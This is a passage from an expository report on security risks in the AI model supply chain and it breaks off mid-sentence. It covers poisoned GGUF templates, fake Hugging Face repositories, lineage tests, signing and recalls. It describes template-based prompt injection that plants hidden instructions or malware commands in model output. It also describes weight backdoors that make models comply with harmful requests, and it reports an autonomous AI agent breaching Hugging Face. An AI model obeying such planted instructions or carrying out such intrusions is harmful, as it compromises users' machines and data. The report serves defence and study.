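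Users also depend on the software that reads the files. Flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, became public in July 2026. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) mentions an attack on the software for YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. The attackers altered the code that downloads and loads models to make it run a cryptocurrency miner, which a safe weight format could not have prevented.

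### Templates that instruct the model

A poisoned template can do harm without escaping its sandbox. An attacker can use it to give the model instructions that the user never sees, and can include them only when a message contains certain words. The effect resembles a backdoor, but the model's weights are unchanged. Pillar Security, which described this attack on GGUF files, also warns that a repository can display a clean template online while the downloaded file contains a different one.

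Anyone can read a planted instruction in a template, unlike a backdoor in the weights. According to Pillar Security, Hugging Face had more than 180,000 quantised models in January 2026, about 88% of them in GGUF, and only around 2,600 had distinct templates. A hub or a security company could realistically review those, but few people treat templates as code that needs reviewing.

Attackers were using the method by November 2026. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security project Malspark and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) summarizes in detail how the two groups worked.

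The first account published two models with a Windows program attached after the last table of weights, in a part of the file that software running GGUF models never reads. The program could take control of the machine, steal saved passwords and use the webcam. On 26 November, days after uploading the models, the attacker replaced their templates with versions that made the models begin every answer with a command. Pasting that command into a Windows terminal would extract and start the hidden program. A review of the templates the day before would have found nothing wrong, so approving a repository once does not cover later changes to its files.

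The other account's three models contained no hidden program. When the user's message included a common phrase, their template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. This can work only if the model is part of an agent with permission to run commands. Antivirus software and pickle scanners did not flag the files from either account.

Both attacks used a template to change the model's behaviour in order to get code onto the machine, so neither scanning for dangerous pickle files nor inspecting the weights would have caught them.

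Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. The risk from a GGUF file chosen at random therefore appears low, but this rate is a minimum because the scan covered only one day and left out repositories that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the fake Llama.

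### Why download counts mislead

The headline of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims because it counts every download as an infection. The number of real victims could be far below the 2,428 downloads, and the available evidence does not rule out zero. Loading the five models did nothing by itself. The first two had 1,946 downloads, but copies downloaded before 26 November lacked the template that set off the attack. To be infected, later downloaders had to run the model on Windows and paste in a strange command. The other three models, which were aimed at agents, had 482 downloads, and nobody knows how many of those users had given an agent access to a terminal.

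The download total had risen to 2,807 when Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November, according to 黃's article *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* on the Hong Kong news site HK01. Security researchers collecting samples after the report came out may well have made some of the 379 extra downloads.

Popularity does not show that a model is trustworthy either. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Within weeks, an account called Open-OSS had published a fake version. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the fake copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word but added instructions to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On other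 systems, it failed silently.

The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns, one of which was a first name and surname followed by three digits. The attackers had apparently faked the popularity that made the model look safe, and more people then saw it on the trending list.

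Automated systems can inflate download counts without any dishonesty. The flagged model that appears most often in the public code searched by Nguyen and colleagues is a tiny test model from Hugging Face itself, which programmers mainly use in automated software tests. Such a model can be downloaded many times without anyone choosing it for its quality.

### Borrowed and abandoned names

A model's full name on Hugging Face combines an account name and a model name. The account name is a useful check for original releases, since OpenAI's models, for example, should come from OpenAI's account. The Open-OSS repository failed this check, but some visitors apparently didn't look at the account name. PoisonGPT also relied on a lookalike name in 2023.

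Comparing the account with the official one is a much weaker check for modified copies. Developers often leave quantisation and conversion to the community, so a GGUF version from an unfamiliar account is normal. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same malicious script, all under another account. Five had "GGUF" in their names, including a supposed merge, a supposed distillation and an "uncensored" model, and visitors had no official GGUF account to compare them against. The sixth used the plain name of an original release, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

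Attackers can also claim a model's name before the real model is released. The account behind the hidden Windows program created 14 repositories in one day, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon. Anyone searching for such a model on its release day might have found the attacker's repository first.

Abandoned names that someone else has re-registered are harder to spot because the name itself is correct. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported that other people could register the names of some abandoned accounts. A program that downloads a model by its full name will then get whatever the new owner has uploaded under it. This can happen to an original model or a derivative, but derivatives seem more exposed because hobbyists and short-lived projects publish many of them, while a large developer is less likely to let its account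 lapse. A user who requests an exact revision of the files, rather than the current version, would normally get an error instead of the replacement.

Checkmarx found a related problem with ordinary folder names. People who fine-tune models often save the results in a folder called "checkpoints", and the Hugging Face account name "checkpoints" was unregistered. Loading software commonly accepts either a local folder or a hub name, so if the folder is missing, a program meant to load a private fine-tuned model could request one from a stranger's account. Checkmarx's researchers registered the name to keep it from attackers.

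### Do unsafe files come from unsafe parents?

A flaw in a parent's weights can survive fine-tuning, as earlier experiments showed, but a flaw in its files works differently. The training program loads the parent's numbers into memory, changes them and writes new files. Harmful instructions in the parent's pickle file would run on the computer of the person doing the fine-tuning, and would not normally be copied into the derivative. (A program that had taken over that computer could of course tamper with the new files as well.)

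Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its database by January 2026. A flag means that an automatic scan found a file that might run code when loaded, a suspicious change to the model's structure, or an unsafe operation while the model runs. The researchers then used Hugging Face's "base_model" tags to look for the flagged models' parents and derivatives.

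| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged models | 16,977 |
| Flagged models that declare a parent | 3,765 (22.2%) |
| Of these, models whose parent is also flagged | 57 |
| Flagged models that served as a parent | 136 (0.8%) |
| Derivatives of those 136 | 419 |
| Of these, derivatives that are also flagged | 43 |

Only 1.5% of the flagged models that declare a parent have a flagged parent. In most other cases, the unsafe file probably appeared when somebody saved the derivative, although some parents may have had flaws that no scan had found. The count of 57 is uncertain because the study's text applies it to derivatives, while its summary table lists it among the 530 parents. The 43 flagged derivatives in the last row should be roughly the same group as the 57, counted from the other direction, so the number is small either way.

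Having a flagged parent seems to raise the risk. Of the 419 derivatives, 43 (about 10%) were flagged, compared with at most about 1.2% of all models in the database (16,977 of the 1.4 million repositories covered by April 2025). The most likely reason is that training software often saves a model in the format it came in. One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had 24 derivatives, and only four of them had moved to safetensors. Most of the 24 had never been scanned, so the 10% may be too low.

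Four parent models account for 206 of the 419 derivatives, and the image-recognition model YOLO11 alone accounts for 100. The derivatives had 22,963 downloads in total, more than half of them for versions of the model that classifies text as positive or negative.

A scanner's flag does not prove that a file is dangerous or that anyone meant harm. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25.1%. All 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe were among those harmless models. ModelScan, the open-source scanner from the company behind Nguyen and colleagues' database, wrongly flagged only 4.2% of the harmless files it could read, but it could read only about 70% of the files. Since malicious models are rare, even a 4% error rate could mean that most flagged files are harmless.

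Some truly dangerous files also come from researchers testing an idea. ReversingLabs thought the two malicious models it found looked more like an experiment than an attack campaign, but loading either one would still have given an outsider control of the user's machine.

A flag also doesn't mean that anyone ran the file. Nguyen and colleagues found mentions of 3,757 of the flagged models in 5,040 GitHub repositories, but some of those mentions may be in code that nobody uses. They looked more closely at 817 repositories and found 553 places where a program would load a flagged model without the relevant protection. None of the recurring patterns in that code checked the model's hash or origin. Some of the 553 cases are probably safe with an up-to-date version of PyTorch, because the count includes programs that don't mention PyTorch's restricted mode, which is now on by default. In 48 cases,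 however, the programmer had deliberately turned on `trust_remote_code`.

### Are derivatives the riskier choice?

The data on flagged models don't suggest that fine-tuned models are more likely than original ones to contain malicious files. Only 22.2% of flagged models declare a parent, compared with up to 40% of all models in Laufer and colleagues' records, so models with a declared parent may be less common among flagged models than on the hub as a whole. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different dates and attackers have no reason to fill in the parent tag truthfully.

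Attackers seem to prefer posing as modifiers. The three campaigns of 2026 produced 14 malicious repositories disguised as usable models: the Open-OSS fake and its six relatives, the five GGUF models, and the ARTEX agent's two. Twelve had names that suggested a conversion, a fine-tune or an uncensored version. Fourteen repositories are too few to calculate a risk per download, and modified copies make up much of what people upload anyway. But I think posing as a modifier is easier, because a fake conversion only has to look like one of many, while users can compare a fake original release with the developer's own account.

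For users, the main difference is how easily they can rule out a fake. They can find the original Privacy Filter by following a link from OpenAI's website, but to get an uncensored GGUF version of a new Qwen model, they have to judge a stranger by a name, a model card and a download count, all of which the stranger can fake.

### The hub as a single point of trust

Even users who find the right account depend on the hub to deliver the files the account's owner uploaded. In July 2026 attackers broke into Hugging Face. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion, which began with a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed uploads: its systems ran code supplied with a dataset, and they mishandled a template in a dataset's configuration.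 Similar custom-code and template attacks target people who download models. A hub faces the same danger on a much larger scale because it constantly opens files from strangers.

The attackers reached internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had changed any public models, datasets or Spaces (the applications it hosts), which Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reports. It said it had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. Its statement about models is weaker than verification of every file, which would be a large job across some three million repositories.

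If intruders gained the ability to replace hosted weights, they could poison both original models and derivatives under their correct names. Comparing the download with a hash shown on the same site might not reveal the change, because the intruders might be able to replace the hash too. Users are better protected if the developer publishes the hash elsewhere or signs the file with a key that the hub does not hold.

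## Tracing a fine-tuned model back to its origin

A developer's signature can show where a pre-trained model came from, because one party made all of it. A fine-tuned model has at least two makers, and a user can learn little about the earlier ones from the last one's signature. To find out which flaws the model may have inherited, or whether a warning about a parent model applies to it, the user has to reconstruct its history from the uploaders' documentation or from the weights.

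### What the record has to contain

A record of Meta's original Llama release needs to include the developer's name, the version, the file hashes and whatever Meta discloses about the training. If a hospital fine-tunes a software firm's medical version of Llama, the hospital's record needs all of that, plus the data and training steps that both the firm and the hospital used, and any merge, conversion or quantisation along the way. Any gap in the record limits what anyone can check.

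The parent's exact version is easy to get wrong. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) describes an adapter whose Hugging Face page presented it as suitable for Llama-3.1, although its configuration file named the older Llama-3 as its parent. The two models have tables of the same size, so the adapter attaches to either without an error. Llama-3.1 merged with four sound adapters answered 61.5% of questions correctly on a school mathematics benchmark. Adding the mismatched adapter lowered the score to 38.1%.

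They also compared the model's answers to ten short prompts with and without each adapter. The mismatched adapter changed the predicted next words by an amount within the range seen for the sound adapters. A quick trial would therefore have missed the mismatch, which was visible in one line of the configuration file.

### What uploaders leave out

Horwitz and colleagues estimate that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent, a figure Bin Adil and Aamir cite in their July 2026 description of modelDNA. Some of these models presumably have no parent to name. But the field for naming a parent is optional and nobody verifies it, so when it is empty, a user can't tell whether the model is original or an undeclared derivative.

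Derivative models also tend to have shorter documentation than their parents, even though they have more history to explain. Laufer and colleagues found that about 67% of all models had a model card. Derivatives with a declared parent almost always had one, but on average it was about half as long as the parent's, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. A short card can still be good, since training software may record its own settings more reliably than a person would, but the software can't explain where the data came from unless someone provides that information.

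Laufer and colleagues found that even the declared licence differed between a parent model and its derivative in 15% of the pairs they examined. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone passing on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, but derivatives of models under that licence most often had licences with no such requirement.

Aharon and colleagues measured how often searching for a model's adapters finds ones that fit it. They searched Hugging Face for adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and drew 40 at random from each set of results. An adapter passed if its configuration file named that exact model as its parent and its weights were large enough to have a real effect. Six of the 80 passed, all for the Llama model. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named another parent and 11 had almost no effect. In three further searches, for two smaller Llama models and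 one Qwen model, 12 of 120 adapters passed.

Most of the rejected adapters are probably not defective. One made for version 0.2 of Mistral may work well with that version, and a check that compares names could also reject an adapter made using another upload of the same weights. The figures show how easily someone who trusts the search results could attach an adapter to the wrong model.

### Comparing weights

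Weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on the uploader's honesty. Training from scratch starts at random numbers, so two independently trained models end up with unrelated weights even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way. The usual measure of resemblance is the cosine similarity of two lists of weights, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. If fine-tuning changes a table of weights by a fraction r of its size, in a direction unrelated to the original weights, the cosine between old and new is 1/√(1 + r²). The largest difference Han and Takahashi found between a Llama derivative and the instruct version was 18.3%, which would still give a cosine of about 0.98. For two unrelated lists of 500,000 numbers, the cosine is typically around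 0.001 by chance.

modelDNA uses this measure along with three others, such as how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer. It samples the same positions in every model, so it has to read only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file, and compares the sample with those of 37 well-known original models. It reports a parent only if the estimated probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90 it describes the match as suggestive.

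Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 published models whose makers had documented the parent somewhere other than in the hub's tag. They scored 13 of these against eight candidate parents, and modelDNA ranked the right one first every time. It made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest probability for a true pair was 0.94, and the highest for a false one was 0.66. They set the other two models aside because they expected the tool to abstain on them. One had extra layers, and modelDNA found no match for it. The other was a four-bit copy in a format the tool can't unpack, though it still ranked the true parent first.

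The test is small, as Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge. A tool that wrongly matched 2.8% of unrelated pairs would still have about a one in 20 chance of making no errors on 107 independent pairs. They also left out wrong parents from the right family, such as Mistral version 0.3 for a model made from version 0.1, because these really are related. When two such versions score almost equally, modelDNA reports a tie. That is reasonable, but telling close versions apart can matter a great deal, as the mismatched Llama adapter shows.

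Merging is less of an obstacle than it might seem. If a merge is a weighted sum of its parents, then a sample of its weights is the same weighted sum of the parents' samples:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

The tool finds the α values that fit best. For a merge of three models with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, it did not certify the model as a merge, because the merging method had added so much random variation that the fit was not clearly better than a closely related single parent can produce by chance. The tool also needs the right candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave it a model's grandparents but not its true parent, it assigned one of the grandparents a weight of 0.44.

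Quantisation leaves the parent easy to recognise. A four-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. But rounding to four bits moves the weights about as far as light fine-tuning does, so modelDNA can't reliably tell whether someone altered the model before quantising it, which is what a user worried about tampering needs to know.

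Comparing weights can miss a model's origin in two cases. A distilled student shares no weights with its teacher, so no test of the weights can connect them. A maker can also hide the parent by reordering or rotating the model's internal units, much as Tan and colleagues proposed to protect a derivative from jailbreaks. One of modelDNA's four measures still works after such changes, but Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that it would catch someone determined to evade it.

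### Which model came first

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a high value shows that two models are related but not which is the parent. This matters when somebody finds a flaw in one of them, because a flaw in the parent may put its other derivatives at risk, while a flaw added in fine-tuning the child doesn't affect the parent.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) infers which of two models is the parent by using a third model from the same family, the witness. The method relies on the tendency of different fine-tuning runs to move the weights in unrelated directions. In a simplified example with only two weights, the parent is at (0, 0), and fine-tuning takes one child to (1, 0) and another, the witness, to (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so the cosine between them is 0. From the first child, the direction to the parent is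 (−1, 0) and the direction to the witness is (−1, 1). Both directions partly or wholly reverse the first child's fine-tuning, so the cosine between them is higher, at 1/√2, or about 0.71. The method takes the model with the lower cosine to be the parent.

Real models follow the pattern well. Across 176 language models in 16 families, the cosine averaged 0.02 when measured from parents and 0.55 when measured from children. The next table gives the share of parent–child pairs that the method ordered correctly. The last column averages over every available witness.

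| Test | One witness | All witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary derivatives | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Merges of two models from one family | 95.7–97.0% | 97.5–100% |
| Every model rounded to 8 bits | 97.0% | 100% |
| Only the child rounded to 8 bits | 99.3% | 100% |

The rows use different sets of models, so the higher figures for rounded models don't mean that rounding helps. Two older methods that look at each model separately got 74% and 77% of the ordinary pairs right.

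The method is weakest for a lightly trained child. If the first child had moved only to (0.01, 0), the cosine measured from it would be 0.01, and a slight resemblance between the two fine-tuning runs would reverse the answer. The method is also less accurate at telling a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82% (the average of its success rates on the two kinds of pair). It can place a merged model below the family's original model but can't identify the models that were merged. Li, Zeng and colleagues didn't test the method on four-bit copies, which many people run, or on models that someone had altered to produce a wrong answer.

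The evaluation is also somewhat circular. The researchers took the true parents from Hugging Face's metadata and model descriptions, the records that lineage tests are supposed to check. Bin Adil and Aamir avoided this by using the makers' own documentation, which limited them to a much smaller test.

### Why a false match matters

In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' layer-by-layer spread of weights, whereas unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation, and the analysis disappeared from the web. The dispute continued in the press, with no neutral party able to repeat the calculation.

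A wrong match can damage a company's reputation or draw it into a licence dispute. In security work, it might lead users to abandon a sound model wrongly linked to a flawed one. This is why modelDNA abstains readily, prints the typical scores of unrelated models beside every result, and describes a match as "statistically consistent" with derivation.

People also have reasons to claim false relationships between models. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider someone who wants credit for a successful model and presents one of its close relatives, such as a grandparent, as its parent. A test that only detects whether two models are related would support the claim. An uploader could also name a respected but unrelated model as the parent. Comparing the weights would help a buyer here, because unrelated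 models are easy to tell from related ones.

### When only an interface is available

Customers without access to a hosted model's weights can still compare its answers with another model's. Derived models tend to choose the same words as their parent more often than unrelated models do. A test by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena uses this similarity to judge whether two models are related. When Li, Zeng and colleagues ran it on their 176 models, it identified 146 of 160 true relationships (91%) and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

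That is a strong result for anyone checking a particular suspicion, but it is less useful for searching the whole hub. At the same error rate, comparing one hosted model with three million others would produce about 1,250 false matches, and because the rate is based on a single error, it could easily be several times too high or too low. The test also doesn't show which of two related models was derived from the other. A provider's hidden instructions and filters might disturb the results, since the customer sees the output of the whole service, not of the model alone.

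Shang and colleagues describe a sensible sequence for an owner who suspects that someone has copied their model. The owner first compares the two models' outputs and, if they are similar enough, asks for access to the suspect model's weights through legal channels. An ordinary customer cannot use those channels to get the weights and usually has to take the provider's word for which model was fine-tuned.

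### What a signature covers

A model's maker can use a signature to state its origin in advance, whereas tests on weights estimate the origin after the fact. The maker computes the hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those files.

The OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has a model-signing format that puts the hashes of all the files in a bundle under one signature. It stores the signature separately so that the model's files don't change. Makers can sign with a company certificate, a bare key, or a service that ties the signature to an online account. NVIDIA uses the format to sign every model version in its catalogue, including the configuration and tokeniser files.

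The user still has to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of a signing tool, gives a verification command that takes the signer's claimed identity as an input. Checking that identity is essential because the makers of the fake Privacy Filter could have validly signed their upload under their own name.

A signature also protects only the files on its list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs the weights but not the templates and metadata, which people often edit later. Signing the entire bundle and verifying it when the model runs stops that attack, but few deployments automate the verification. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers have begun to sign models in earnest, but that checking signatures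 when servers download the models is still manual. The closest thing to a remedy it identifies is a Sigstore tool, also distributed by Red Hat, that can check a model before the server starts.

### A signed parent, an unsigned adapter and a signed merge

Suppose a developer signs and releases a parent model, and a stranger uploads an unsigned adapter for it. A company then merges the two, signs the result and sells it.

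| File | What a buyer can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, signed by its developer | The developer signed exactly these files | Whether its training data was clean |
| Adapter, unsigned | That it is the file the company used, if the company published its hash | Who made it, and from what data |
| Merge, signed by the company | The company signed exactly these files | Whether it really came from that parent and that adapter |

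If the adapter contains a backdoor, so does the merged model, and both signatures remain valid. The company has truthfully confirmed that the model is its own. The developer's signature doesn't carry over to the merged model, because its list of hashes no longer matches the files. A buyer therefore can't use the signatures to confirm a seller's claim that a model is "built on a signed model".

The company could help buyers trace the merged model by signing a statement that lists the hashes of the parent and the adapter and the settings it used. Anyone could then repeat the sum W + BA and compare the result with the file on sale. If the adapter is no longer on the hub, a buyer with the parent's weights can subtract them from the merged model's weights. The result should have the adapter's rank, apart from rounding errors, and any other difference would show that the company did something it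 hadn't mentioned. These calculations establish only which components went into the model, not whether the adapter is safe, so somebody still has to test how the merged model behaves.

### Signed originals and quantised copies

Subtraction doesn't work for quantised copies. To show that such a copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the quantisation and get the same file. Software projects have made this kind of check routine. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) notes that the Linux distribution Debian can now rebuild more than 96% of its packages bit for bit in its tests.

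Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. For 148 of them, an outsider could obtain the source weights and any calibration data used to guide the rounding. But none of the 198 recorded the environment (compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings) in which the copy was made, and only 19 model cards named the version of the conversion software. By the researchers' standard, nobody could verify any of the copies from the published records. That standard is strict, since GGUF has no field for the environment.

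Only a few details are missing from the published information. Using that information alone, Liu and Tsai could reproduce none of the files in a common four-bit format from four of the repositories. They then worked out how the makers' software had rounded intermediate results and, for some models, which tables it stored at which precision. With these details, they reproduced seven of eight quantised files exactly on standard PC processors. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on every machine they tried and raised perplexity by only 0.06%. If makers of quantised copies adopted this setting, outsiders could check their work by comparing hashes.

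Exact agreement is worth the effort because a check that accepts approximate agreement can miss tampering. When Liu and Tsai allowed for harmless differences between machines, someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights without being detected, or 16 million weights in a model with 8 billion. A carefully targeted edit could escape detection altogether. Even an exact match does not protect against full-precision models like those of Egashira and colleagues, which become harmful when an honest user quantises them.

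### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components. The newest general guidance is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its international partners published on 29 July 2026. It replaces a 2021 list, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, according to ASD's ACSC, Australia's cybersecurity agency.

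The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first list of minimum elements for AI in May. It adds entries for models, datasets and the system around them to the ordinary software list. A model's entry includes its name, version, producer, hash, licence and training properties, and an identifier that can be used to look it up in databases. The model's description should cover its lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned or distilled from and any known derivatives. A separate field can record that one component is largely derived from another.

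These fields would hold most of what the hospital needs to write down. But the guidance is voluntary, and the lineage entry is part of a general description that also covers capabilities and limitations. A maker could comply by writing "based on Llama", which doesn't identify the version. The guidance would be more useful for tracing flaws if it asked for the parent's hash, since a program can match hashes without interpreting prose. An SBOM's accuracy also depends on what its author enters. The G7's list includes the author's signature, which shows who made the claims, and a buyer can test the claim about the parent by comparing the models' weights.

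### Recalling a flawed parent

Suppose researchers find a backdoor in a popular parent model, and its developer releases a repaired version. If the flawed component were a software library, a public advisory would list the affected versions, scanners would check each product's list of components against it, and developers would replace the library with the fixed version. They could usually leave the rest of their code alone, because the product refers to the library as a separate part.

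A fine-tuned model contains its parent's weights in altered form. Write its weights as W_old + Δ, where Δ is everything that fine-tuning changed. When the developer replaces W_old with W_new on the hub, nothing happens to the derivative. Its owner might try adding the same change to the parent's new weights:

W_new + Δ

For an adapter, that only means attaching it to the new version. But Δ was trained to work with the old weights, and it can fail on a different version of the parent, as the Llama adapter that ruined a merge shows. A narrow repair would probably change the parent much less than the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 did, so the shortcut may sometimes work, but the owner would have to test that the model still performs its task and that the repair still works. Fine-tuning the new parent from the beginning is the dependable alternative, but it requires the original data and settings.

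Each generation of fine-tuning adds to the delay in passing on a repair. Most of the derivatives in IBM's Granite family descend from other people's fine-tunes, so their makers would have to wait for those people to act or start again from IBM's repaired model. If each owner took a month, the repair would take five months to reach a model five generations down, and a single abandoned model in between would stop it from being passed on. Developers would also have to redo quantised copies and merges.

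An advisory system for models would have to identify releases by hash, since a name can pass to a different owner, and it would need the parent's hash for every derivative. It would also have to link quantised and converted copies, because each has its own hash. Where uploaders haven't supplied the parent's hash, a hub could run lineage tests and warn of a possible connection, clearly marked as an estimate so that a false match doesn't lead users to reject a sound model.

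The advisory would also need to explain how far the flaw is likely to spread. A vulnerable version of a library is usually vulnerable wherever a program uses the faulty function, but a backdoor may fade in some derivatives and survive in others, and harmful code in a parent's files seldom reaches its derivatives. The family tree can show which models to examine, but they must be tested to find out which are affected. The advisory could include sample prompts to test for a jailbreak, but testing for a backdoor may require the trigger, and publishing that would give it to attackers while thousands of derivatives still responded to it. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public, and a hub could similarly test the derivatives it hosts before the details are published.

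The warning then has to reach people who downloaded the model months ago. Hubs can put notices on pages and disable repositories, but neither affects a copy on a company's own server. Software that loads models could check each model's hash against a public list of advisories, much as scanners check software libraries. The G7 guidance describes records with fields for identifiers, hashes and producers, which would support such a service, but it doesn't assign anyone to send warnings.

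No hub can track private derivatives. Only the hospital knows that its model descends from the firm's, so a warning about the firm's model helps only if the hospital recorded the exact version it used and checks that record against new advisories. A fine-tuning service can respond more easily because it knows which parent model it used for each customer and holds the resulting weights. It could also retrain every affected model if it has kept the training files.

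## Choosing and checking a model before use

Suppose a bank wants an assistant that answers customers' questions and can look up their accounts. It could use a large provider's hosted model or run a well-known developer's open model on its own servers, both as released. It could also fine-tune that open model on its old support chats, or download a version that a stranger has fine-tuned for banking support and uploaded to a hub.

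| Option | Who could have tampered with it | Published safety tests | Private data at stake | Who would fix a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider's staff, and anyone whose text reached its training data | Apply while the provider serves the version it tested | Customers' messages, which go to the provider | The provider, for every customer at once |
| Open model as released | The developer, anyone whose text reached its training data, and the hub | Apply if the bank runs the files the developer tested | Customers' messages, which stay with the bank | The developer, but the bank must install the new version |
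| Same model, fine-tuned in-house | All of these, plus the bank's staff, tools and data suppliers | Background only, so the bank must repeat them | Customers' messages, and old chats that the model may memorise | The developer repairs the parent, then the bank retrains |
| Stranger's fine-tune | Everyone behind the parent, plus the stranger and the stranger's tools and data suppliers | The parent's are background only, and the stranger's are hard to verify | Customers' messages, and any private data the stranger trained on | Possibly nobody |

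A bank that runs an open model as released is using the developer's own files. If the bank instead downloads a four-bit copy from a community account, an outsider made the last change to the weights, so the bank is in much the same position as with the stranger's fine-tune.

The hosted model is the hardest to inspect, but its provider may repair a flaw that the bank would never have noticed.

### Is a well-known original the safer component?

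The usual arguments for choosing a well-known pre-trained model have some truth but are weaker than they seem: that many people have examined it, that few have altered it, and that the company supplying it has a reputation to protect.

A popular model gets more testing than a fine-tune with 200 downloads. Its users will find weak refusals, common jailbreaks and broken templates fairly quickly, but they are much less likely to find a backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a trigger that is an ordinary statement about the current year. A filter can't identify such a sentence as suspicious, and a standard test set may not include it. Attackers also study popular models, and Tan and colleagues' inherited jailbreaks depend on attackers having a public parent model to practise on.

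Whether anyone can identify a model's contributors probably matters more than how many there are. A derivative has all of its parent's contributors plus its own. The parent's include everyone whose web pages ended up in the pre-training data, and nobody could list them. Fine-tuning adds only a few people, but each of their examples has far more influence. The bank could name everyone who touched its own fine-tuning file, but not everyone who touched the stranger's.

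The supplier's identity is the strongest part of the argument. A known developer can sign its files, publish tests of those exact files, accept reports of flaws and release a repaired version. This doesn't prove that the training data was clean. The supplier's identity also doesn't count against in-house fine-tuning, because the bank itself makes the last change.

One objection is that a popular parent is a better target because a flaw in it reaches all its derivatives. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that people reuse each other's models because training is so expensive, which means that compromising one widely used model can affect many users. This gives a regulator good reason to worry if every bank builds on the same parent, but it's a poor reason to prefer a derivative of that parent, since the derivative may well contain the same flaw.

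Further fine-tuning is a reasonable way for the bank to correct unwanted behaviour it can see, because it can measure the result. It is unreliable for behaviour the bank can't see, because the same training can weaken a backdoor in one model and strengthen it in another. Li and colleagues tested this on five models in which they had planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. After they trained each model on 50 examples of refusals, the backdoor's success rate fell from 56% to 6% in Qwen3-4B's instruct version but rose from 82% to 88% in Llama-3.2-3B's instruct version.

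The unmodified open model is therefore a sensible default if the bank wants to run its own. The published tests cover it, and somebody is likely to fix any flaws found in it. If it isn't good enough, the bank can fine-tune it in-house, which adds risks that the bank can at least examine. The stranger's fine-tune would justify the extra checking only if it were much better than anything the bank could train itself.

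### Testing a derivative beside its parent

Someone who has both a derivative and its parent can run the same prompts through each, using the same template, hidden instructions and generation settings. The bank's prompts should include ordinary support questions, harmful requests, jailbreaks known to work on the parent, and questions on unrelated subjects, because training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on other subjects too. OWASP also advises attacking a third-party model in the uses its buyer plans for it.

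The tester should compare the answers prompt by prompt, not just the totals. Suppose that, out of 500 harmful requests, the parent complies with 20 and the derivative with 35. Behind those totals, the derivative complies with 25 requests that the parent refused and refuses 10 that the parent answered. If fine-tuning had made no real difference, each of the 35 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the gap between the two kinds would have a standard deviation of

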